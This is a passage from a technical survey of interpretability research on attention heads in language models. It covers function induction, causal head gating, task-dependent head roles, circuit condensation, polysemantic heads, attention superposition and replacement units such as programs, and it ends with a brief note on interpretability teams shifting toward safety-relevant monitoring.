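To trace how the model does this, they patched in activations from prompts with ordinary sums. They describe three groups of heads:

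1. At each wrong answer in the examples, previous-token heads attend to the equals sign just before it. The stream at the equals sign already contains the model's own prediction, so these heads can record how the given answer differs from it.
2. At the final equals sign, "function induction" heads attend to the answers in the examples and write the instruction to add one.
3. Heads near the end of the network combine this with the ordinary sum.

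The arrangement is like ordinary induction, except that the later heads retrieve an operation instead of a token. Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary sums. Accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. So the function induction heads are separable from ordinary addition, at least on these prompts, though taking the replacements from ordinary sums may have made that result more likely.

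The six heads do different parts of the task. Ye and colleagues added each head's output to prompts such as "2=2" followed by "3=", where the natural answer is 3, and measured the change in the logits. L39H7 raised the logit of the next number up, and L32H1 raised the logits of all larger digits. Three weaker heads outside the original six also contributed, and one of them, L24H9, lowered the logit of the natural answer. Together, the nine outputs favoured adding one. In Quirke's experiments, most single heads failed to carry an operation from one prompt to another, so the operation may need several heads to transfer.

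Replacing the six heads also lowered accuracy on four other tasks: adding two to each sum, choosing the letter after the right answer in a multiple-choice test, shifting letters two places in the alphabet, and adding in base 8. The model kept some ability on the multiple-choice and alphabet tasks, so other heads must contribute to those.

The base-8 results show what the heads add to the new task. Some sums have the same digits in base 8 as in base 10, but others need a correction to the last digit or to both digits. Ye and colleagues tested 100 prompts of each kind.

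| Correction to the ordinary sum | Example | Right answers | Right answers with the six heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 + 24 = 36 | 93% | 100% |
| Last digit | 26 + 17 = 45, not 43 | 14% | 0% |
| Both digits | 14 + 24 = 40, not 38 | 16% | 0% |

Without the heads, the model always gave the ordinary sum. With them, it sometimes made the right correction, sometimes missed one and occasionally made one that wasn't needed. The heads can supply a simple shift, but base 8 also requires a rule for when to apply it. A model can evidently reuse a head group on a task that the group only partly suits.

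Ye and colleagues found similar groups in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads were in layers 29 to 31, whereas the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified were all before layer 20. All the tasks involve some kind of shift, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the same heads would learn other operations.

### Causal head gating

These studies describe what a group does while the rest of the model runs normally. To find out whether a head's importance depends on the other heads, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, gave every head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained all the gates together to minimise

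loss(G) = − Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ log( G_h / (1 − G_h) )

The first sum runs over the examples of a task, where y is the correct continuation of the prompt x, and favours gates that improve the model's predictions. The second sum runs over the heads. Its logarithm is positive for gates above 0.5 and negative for gates below, so a positive λ pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them closed. Nam and colleagues limited the size of the second term so that it would mainly affect heads that made little difference to the predictions.

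They first trained the gates with λ set to zero. They then trained them twice more, both times starting from those gates, with a positive λ to give G⁺ and a negative λ to give G⁻. Each head falls into one of three classes depending on its two gate values. The values in the table's last column are invented.

| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: removal hurts | High | High | G⁻ | 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.90 |
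| Interfering: removal helps | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | 0.08 and 0.03 give 0.92 |
| Irrelevant: removal changes little | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | 0.97 and 0.04 give 0.93 |

A facilitating head stays open even under pressure to close, an interfering head stays closed even under pressure to open, and an irrelevant head opens or closes depending on the pressure. When Nam and colleagues removed heads in order of their scores, the model's predictions changed in the expected direction for each class.

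The method was applied to four Llama 3 models from 2024, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and every fit was repeated with ten random seeds. A head counted as facilitating or interfering if its score was at least 0.5. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were in one of these two classes in at least one fit, but far fewer were in the same class in every fit. The table gives the range over the four models.

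| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten fits | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Mathematics is the exception, with many more heads that are always needed. More heads were also facilitating at a time, on average 52.6% for mathematics compared with 25.6% for syntax and 27.4% for common sense. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task. The mathematical texts were worked solutions, so a model had to understand English, reason in several steps and write formulas, and a head needed for any of these would count.

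### Whether redundancy explains the changing classes

Nam and colleagues conclude that heads are not very modular. In their view, a head belongs to many overlapping circuits, any of which can do the task, and its role depends on which other heads are active.

Much of the variation would also appear if heads had fixed roles and the model had spares. Suppose that four heads do exactly the same job and the task needs only one of them. With a negative λ, training keeps one open and closes the other three, and the random seed determines which one survives. Each head then has a 25% chance of being facilitating in any one fit. Over ten fits, the chance that it is facilitating at least once is

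1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94

and the chance that it is facilitating every time is about one in a million. So 94% of such heads would matter in some fit and almost none would matter in all of them, although no head had changed its role. The figures for syntax look much like this. Self-repair is evidence that models do contain heads that can stand in for one another.

Redundancy can't explain all the changes in class, because it would only move a head between facilitating and irrelevant. For syntax, the share of heads that facilitated at least once and the share that interfered at least once add up to at least 119% in every model, so at least 19% of heads must have been in both classes. Some of these changes may be noise from the fitting, but probably not all.

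Even a switch from helping to interfering doesn't prove that a head's role has changed. For example, a head that suppresses copying may lower the loss when the copying heads are active but raise it in a fit that has closed their gates, even though its role is the same in both. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal what a head computes. Their results are strong evidence that a head's usefulness depends on the other heads, but only weak evidence that its role does. A direct test would compare what the same head attends to and writes under two sets of gates.

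### Separating instructions from examples

A variant of the method searches for gates that remove one ability and spare another. It minimises

loss on the task to keep − loss on the task to forget

with a negative λ, so that training closes the gates of heads that only the second task needs. Nam and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its plural. The model could learn each task either from ten examples or from a written instruction with one example.

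The gates were trained on five tasks to make the model forget one prompt format, either examples or written instructions, and keep the other. They were then tested on the sixth task. When the gates targeted learning from examples, accuracy on the new task fell to zero for prompts with ten examples. Accuracy with written instructions held up well for three of the six tasks and less well for the others. When the gates targeted instructions, learning from examples held up well for four of the six.

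The model formed plurals with 98% accuracy when given either instructions or examples. Gates that removed instruction following lowered accuracy to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. Gates that removed learning from examples lowered accuracy to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions. The heads used to infer this task from examples evidently overlap with heads that the model needs to follow the instruction or produce the plural.

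The transfer to new tasks is good evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different heads. But training searched the possible combinations of gates for one that would separate the abilities, and it could have found one even if the model had no natural boundary between them. The heads whose gates were closed are therefore not necessarily a module that the model uses as a unit.

### The same heads under different tasks

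Changing the task can change what a head responds to, even without gates. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* with prompts that list three facts about a small network. Each fact states whether one invented place name links to another. One prompt might then ask whether the link in fact 1 is present, while another asks about the link in fact 2.

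They compared the heads' responses without changing the prompt. At an early layer, they took the average residual stream on prompts about fact 2 and subtracted the average on prompts about fact 1. When they added the difference to a run on a prompt about fact 1, the model answered about fact 2 instead. This worked in both directions in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-14B, on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random changes at the same layer never altered the answer.

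They then changed one fact at a time and measured how much two chosen heads responded to each. In Gemma, fact 2's share of the response rose after the early edit by 78.9 percentage points in the earlier head and 97.1 in the later head. In Qwen, the increases were 68.7 and 91.8 points. The two heads were not unusual, since most heads in the late layers shifted in the same direction. They were also not responsible for the switch, since restoring either head's pre-edit output undid less than 2% of the change in the answer.

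These results rule out descriptions such as "this head reads fact 2", but the head could still have a fixed role of reading whichever fact the task requires. Similarly, name movers are considered to have the same role even though they copy different names on different prompts.

The way the heads affect one another is harder to reconcile with fixed roles. Mohapatra and Bassett shifted the earlier head's output in two directions and recorded how the later head's output changed. They used these measurements to estimate a linear map from changes in the earlier head to changes in the later one, once before the edit and once after it. If the connection between the heads were the same in both cases, both maps would predict the later head's response equally well.

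In an invented example with one number per head, pushing the earlier head by 1 moves the later head by 0.8 before the edit and by 0.2 after it. The average of the two maps is 0.5. If a changed fact then moves the earlier head by 2 after the edit, the map for the current task (0.2) predicts that the later head will move by 0.4, while the average predicts 1.0. If the later head actually moves by 0.5, the squared error is 0.01 for the current task's map and 0.25 for the average.

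In the real models, using the map for the current task instead of the average map reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma and by 5.0% in Qwen. The connection clearly depends on the task in Gemma, but accounting for the task improves the prediction only slightly in Qwen. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated both maps on the same prompt where they made the prediction, so the test does not show that a map would work on new prompts.

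The relevance of a fact can also change how strongly one head affects another. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on questions that ask whether two links are both present, so one link can affect the answer only if the other is present. They made the same change to the earlier head's output when the link could affect the answer and when it could not. The later head's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the link could affect the answer.

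A head's weights are the same on every prompt, but its role includes which later components use its output, and that can depend on the task. A circuit diagram with one fixed strength for each connection will therefore be wrong for some prompts, even if it includes the right heads.

### Training a model to use a smaller circuit

Instead of searching for modules in a finished model, researchers can train the model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does this by alternating between pruning and training:

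1. Rank the remaining edges between components by attribution score.
2. Cut the lowest-scoring 30%, by giving those edges their values from a matched prompt with a different answer.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, until the pruned model's predictions match those of the original model as closely as possible.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task is within 5 percentage points of its starting value and perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) has risen by no more than 5% on a set of other prompts. If not, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

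The adapter is less likely to learn a new way to do the task if it is trained to match the original predictions, not just the right answer.

Senthil Kumar tested the method on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The trained circuits were smaller than the best circuits from attribution patching in 30 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 8.1. The same pruning without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, so the gain comes mainly from changing the weights. The reduction in size also varied by behaviour, averaging a factor of about 18 for IOI and induction, 5.1 for subject–verb agreement and 2.7 for completing Python documentation.

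For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the trained circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which were among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' 2022 circuit. An equally accurate circuit from the untrained model had 61 heads, including 25 of those 26. Training therefore left out many heads with no known role, but also some that Wang and colleagues had identified, including three of the eight backup name movers. The smaller circuit is enough for the task, but it doesn't fully describe how GPT-2 small normally does it.

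The method also requires extra training for each behaviour, and the adapted models predicted general text less well. Their perplexity on Wikipedia articles that Senthil Kumar had not used during pruning rose by a median of 9%, above the 5% limit set for the prompts used to accept cuts. The circuit describes the adapted model, which may differ from the original. The two models chose the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, and most of the remaining edges had ranked highly in the original, so much of the mechanism seems to carry over. But the edge counts leave out whatever the adapter does inside the remaining components.

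Condensing one behaviour made it easier to locate without simplifying the others. After Senthil Kumar condensed the IOI task, for example, attribution patching could find a circuit for it with a median of one-sixteenth as many edges. The circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size.

Training had made the condensed circuits small enough to check completely, but the edges within each circuit still depended on one another. In 48 runs, Senthil Kumar removed each possible pair of edges and compared the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each edge alone. The two figures differed for at least one pair in every circuit, even in circuits with only three edges.

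## Heads with several jobs and jobs spread over several heads

Circuit diagrams are easiest to read if each head does one job and each job belongs to only a few heads. Qwen3-4B breaks the second condition, because about ninety reader heads share one role, though they all attend in much the same way. It is harder to deal with polysemantic heads, which do several unrelated jobs, and with attention superposition, in which several heads share a job that is hard to see in any one of them. Researchers have found a convincing example of a polysemantic head in a large model, but the evidence for attention superposition is still incomplete.

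### One head with three jobs

A role found on one task may be only part of what a head does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined heads on a wide range of text in Claude Haiku 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024. One of them is an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line length. It attends from a newline to an earlier newline and works out the width of the line, with help from heads in the previous layer that count characters. Earlier research had covered only this job. On other text, Luger and colleagues found two more:

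- Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
- The tokenizer also splits long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the later part to the earlier one.

The three jobs accounted for most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at. But the head might process tokens in the same way even when they look different to a person. To check, they collected the head's queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs where it wrote most, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

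This is good evidence of three jobs. However, Luger and colleagues use the analysis only to generate hypotheses, because vectors can differ along directions that have no effect on attention. A stronger test, which they have not yet done, would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and check that the three together reproduce the original head.

A head's job can also have limits that don't show up in examples. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits 1987 to 1999 the same way.

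### Why a head can do this without superposition

Interpretability researchers first found this problem in MLP neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each one. A neuron's meaning then depends on which other neurons are active.

Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several jobs without superposition. A neuron always writes along one fixed direction, and only the amount changes. Suppose a neuron writes (2, 0) for both years and split words. Later components then need input from other neurons to distinguish the two. A head can write along many directions, up to 64 in GPT-2 small, so it might write (2, 0) for a year and (0, 2) for a split word. A later component that reads only the first number then receives only the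 year signal, without help from any other head.

The line-length head may work this way, but Luger and colleagues haven't established whether it does. If it does, separating its jobs requires splitting only that head, unless the jobs are also in superposition, in which case other heads have to be included.

Counting a unit's jobs by the inputs it responds to can be misleading, because unrelated inputs can lead to the same output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. These results concern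 neurons, but they are a reason to check a head's outputs before concluding that it has several jobs. The line-length head passes this check because its outputs also formed three clusters.

### One job that needs many dimensions

Another head in Haiku 3.5 may have only one job, though it seems to have several. Anthropic researchers had found that this middle-layer head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. Luger and colleagues looked at the texts on which the head was most active and found no multiple-choice questions among them. The head was also active on code for classifying sentiment and on a dialogue between two speakers.

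In all the examples analysed, the OV circuit copied content from the attended position. The QK circuit paired content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce that content. Principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

The features that did the matching differed between examples, so Luger and colleagues checked whether the head treats them alike. They multiplied the feature for "correct answer" by the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked content as relevant, but in other contexts. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the key weights bring them together. The same test on the line-length head's year features found only other year features.

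Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad job, finding and copying the item the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they analysed only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The phrase "relevant content" is also so broad that it would fit many kinds of copying.

If the guess is right, this single job still needs many dimensions. The rank of an OV circuit is the number of independent directions in which it can write. If the rank is 1, everything the head writes is a multiple of one vector. Such a head could raise the logit of "John" after attending to "John", but a head that also copies "Mary" must write a second vector, which requires a rank of at least 2. A head that copies whatever it attends to needs many more directions, although a person would call copying one job. The QK circuit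 also needs many dimensions if it has to match many kinds of content.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for a natural division between narrow jobs that write in one direction and broad ones such as copying. They trained a second network to describe an attention layer with features that each write in one direction, then grouped the features that used the same mixture of heads. A large group suggests one job with many dimensions. The groups ranged smoothly from small to large, with no gap between narrow and broad jobs. Splitting heads into pieces of one fixed rank would therefore probably fit some jobs badly.

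### A head that attends away from a country's own cities

Sometimes researchers can isolate one mechanism in a head without learning what the head does overall. Luger and colleagues found a middle-layer head in Haiku 3.5 that often attends between places, people and teams. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. When a list of countries was followed by "Europe", it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

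They then wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all of them are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If nationality made no difference, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's weights explain the result. Luger and colleagues compared the direction of each country's query with the directions of the cities' keys, after subtracting the averages. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities and 0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was 0.17, so the query and key weights reverse the sign. This lowers the scores for the country's own cities, and softmax gives more of the attention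 to other tokens. They call this same-set suppression. Unlike copy suppression, it acts on the head's own attention.

On ordinary text, the pattern is much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had moved information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian organisation to "a", so this was K-composition. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But with the other 51 African countries the median attention was only 0.27, so a difference in country explains only part of the original attention. Some of the head's other examples did not involve places. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of what the head does with places.

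### A census of Mistral 7B

These heads were chosen because they looked interesting, so they don't show how common mixed roles are. In November 2026, Oskin's *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin assigned each head's attention to twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 positions back, or to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

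About 60% of all attention went to attention sinks, which Oskin excluded. For the median head, the most common operation received only 23% of the remaining attention. By Oskin's standard, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. Heads looked purer when Oskin merged the operations into four families, with 191 heads attending almost entirely to nearby tokens.

The census is good evidence that few heads in Mistral 7B have a tidy attention pattern on prose, but weaker evidence that the heads have several jobs, because most of the operations describe how far back a head attends. A head whose only job is to link each pronoun to the person it refers to would look diffuse, since that person may be mentioned five words back or two hundred. The census could also undercount a head's jobs. Haiku's line-length head attends one token back for both years and split words, so the census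 would count two of its three jobs as one operation.

A diffuse head can also have a recognisable role. Oskin looked for heads whose attention to earlier occurrences of the current token best predicted the model's next token, and chose sixteen on each half of the novels separately. Thirteen heads were chosen both times. One of them, L19H19, gave only about 3% of its attention to the tokens that induction would pick out. Oskin didn't remove any heads, so the census doesn't show which of a head's operations affect the output.

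### Whether a job can hide across heads

If a model uses attention superposition, even a perfect description of every head would miss something. Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs, but in May 2026 they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They asked for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are considered together. The heads that Haiku 3.5 uses for line breaks don't qualify, because each makes sense alone. Luger and colleagues also hoped for a more hidden case, in which many heads share a job through their weak attention while their strong attention seems to serve other purposes.

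The evidence from 2025 was indirect. Jermyn and colleagues had trained a multi-token transcoder, a network that imitates an attention layer, on a model with 18 layers. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder describes the residual stream at each position with a few active features.
2. Each feature moves to other positions along its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.
3. A decoder turns the features into an output at their new positions.

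Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well, and its features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. But features that mix heads would also be more efficient if several heads did the same job and each could be understood on its own, as with the reader heads in Qwen3-4B. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the individual heads were uninterpretable.

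Bushnaq and colleagues provided more direct evidence. Their paper is dated April 2026, but according to the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the LessWrong post linking to it came out on 5 May. That was one day after *HeadVis*, so Luger and colleagues may not have known about the results.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads, then divided its weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents:

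W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the residual stream along one direction, v_c, and writes one vector, u_c. In the query and key matrices, u_c has a section for each head, so one subcomponent can change the queries or keys of all six heads. Each head's attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents.

Many sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, so the training favours a set from which the model needs as few as possible at each position. Removing any combination of the unneeded subcomponents must leave the output unchanged. The training tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

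The model ended up with about 10,000 active subcomponents and used an average of 205 at each position. In layer 1, every query and key subcomponent had weights in more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this weak evidence on its own, because a subcomponent might have weights in a head without doing anything useful there, so they traced three behaviours in that layer.

| Behaviour | Subcomponents | Heads involved |
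|---|---|---|
| Attending to recent tokens | Query 316 with key 329 | Strongest in L1H1, also clear in several others |
| Attending to punctuation and line breaks | Query 316 with key 119 | Most heads, at different distances |
| Attending from verbs such as "is" to "it" or "there" | Query 308 with keys 218 and 485 | Mainly L1H3, a little in L1H5 |

The first behaviour has the best causal evidence. Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The heads also seemed to read largely different information from the recent tokens, so they are probably not just copies of one another.

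### Whether the evidence meets the demand

Bushnaq and colleagues' results show that one piece of a model's weights can direct several heads at once, but they don't clearly meet Luger and colleagues' requirement. L1H1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so any standard test would identify it as a previous-token head. A researcher looking at single heads would therefore have found this behaviour, though not how far it extends. The behaviour involving "it" and "there" is mostly in one head.

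Attention to punctuation comes closest to being a job that appears only when the heads are combined, but several heads visibly attend to punctuation on their own. The same pair of subcomponents contributes to it in most of the heads. L1H4 attends to punctuation many tokens back, while L1H0 and L1H5 attend only a few tokens back. The pattern in L1H3 is hard to interpret.

The first two behaviours have another possible explanation. Query subcomponent 316, which matters on 96.7% of tokens, may combine separate mechanisms, one per head, for attending to recent tokens. If these all read the same nearly constant direction in the stream, their sum would have the form of one subcomponent, and training would do little to separate them because they are almost always active together. Removing the subcomponent would disable them all, as it did in the experiment. Removing its section for one head at a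 time, and checking whether the other heads can do the job alone, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Bushnaq and colleagues use "attention head superposition" only for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, and they caution that this might not happen in general. Their model was trained on ordinary text but is far smaller than Haiku 3.5. The study is the strongest evidence here that attention jobs extend across heads, but there is still no clear case of a job that can't be seen in any single head.

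### What could replace the head

If heads are the wrong units, researchers need others. The main candidates describe different parts of an attention layer, so each leaves something out.

| Unit | Takes in | Produces | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output sparse autoencoder | The layer's output at one position | A few active features | Where the information came from and why heads attended there |
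| Low-rank sparse attention | The stream that the layer reads | New attention units that each write in one direction | The unity of jobs that write in many directions |
| Query–key attribution | Two positions, described as features | Pairs of features that make up the attention score | Competition from other positions |
| Parameter subcomponents | The model's weights | Simple pieces that can span heads | Some accuracy, and whole jobs if they need several pieces |
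| Python program | The text | An imitation of the attention pattern | What the head writes |

Sparse autoencoders describe the layer's combined output without attributing it to individual heads. A polysemantic head's jobs can therefore become separate features, and a job shared by several heads can become a single feature. Jermyn and colleagues found the features broadly interpretable, but adding them to circuit diagrams helped less than they had expected. A feature can also receive its contributions from different heads on different prompts. The multi-token transcoder recovers more, showing both where a feature came from and where it went, but it takes the original attention patterns as given.

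Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns new attention patterns as well. According to Luger and colleagues, groups of its features share a QK circuit, and each feature writes in a single direction. Copying is therefore split into many features, such as one for each kind of word, although it might be better understood as one job. The new QK circuits can still have a high rank, so they are hard to interpret for the same reason as the originals.

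Query–key attribution keeps the original head and explains one attention score at a time. Write f_a for the strength of feature a at the reading position, g_b for the strength of feature b at the attended position, and d_a and d_b for their directions. Apart from scaling, and whatever the features fail to describe, the score is

score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b)

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. Luger and colleagues used this method on a Haiku 3.5 head that attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The main pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break. The head was performing induction on rhymes, which would be hard to guess from the tokens alone.

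These explanations apply to single examples. They didn't reveal that the line-length head stops working after 1986, and they can't show a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", which depends on competition between positions. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn a general set of simple feature pairs that would reproduce whole attention patterns. Nearly all of the match came from about a thousand induction features, and adding more features didn't improve it. The team suspected that pairs of single directions are too simple for the task.

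Parameter subcomponents come from the model's weights, so they describe the original computation more directly than a network trained to imitate its outputs. But the description is incomplete. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the subcomponents marked as important, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The other subcomponents also can't be removed in every combination without badly damaging the predictions. Removing the most harmful combination found by a 20-step search changed the predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but removing the one found by a 160-step search changed them drastically (25.3).

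### Programs in place of attention patterns

A program is the easiest of these units to read and test. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed a language model examples of each head's attention and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text. They did this for 1,664 heads in four models released between 2018 and 2024, at a total cost of about $150. The score for a program is

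IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where A is the real attention pattern, Â is the program's, and the sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose a head gives three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of its attention, and the program gives everything to the first. The score is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.54.

The best programs' average score for GPT-2 small is 0.69 in the main text but 0.61 in an appendix. These scores correspond to placing roughly 82% or 76% of the attention correctly. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head, so the programs capture broad types of attention pattern better than what is distinctive about each head. Many of the successful programs mostly attend to the first token, which is often an attention sink.

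Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the heads the programs fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, on the kind of simple stories used to write the programs. Using programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% once 5–10% of the heads had been replaced. This is good evidence that a suitable program preserves something the model needs.

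The results on question answering are less convincing. Hayes and colleagues report that programs could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy, and conclude that the programs almost completely capture those heads' function. But deleting the same heads worked about as well, up to roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's. Over that range, the test can't show whether a program captures what a head does or the task doesn't need that head. Programs did better than deletion once the replacements reached more important heads.

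Even a program that perfectly reproduced a head's attention pattern would explain only half of the head, because the original value and output weights stay in place. It also couldn't separate two jobs that share an attention pattern.

### A change of priorities

No replacement unit yet gives a complete account of an attention layer, and two leading interpretability groups no longer make complete explanations their main aim. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses for AI safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly tried to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to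 work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's reasons include a need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems and a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour may not require a complete list of what its heads do.
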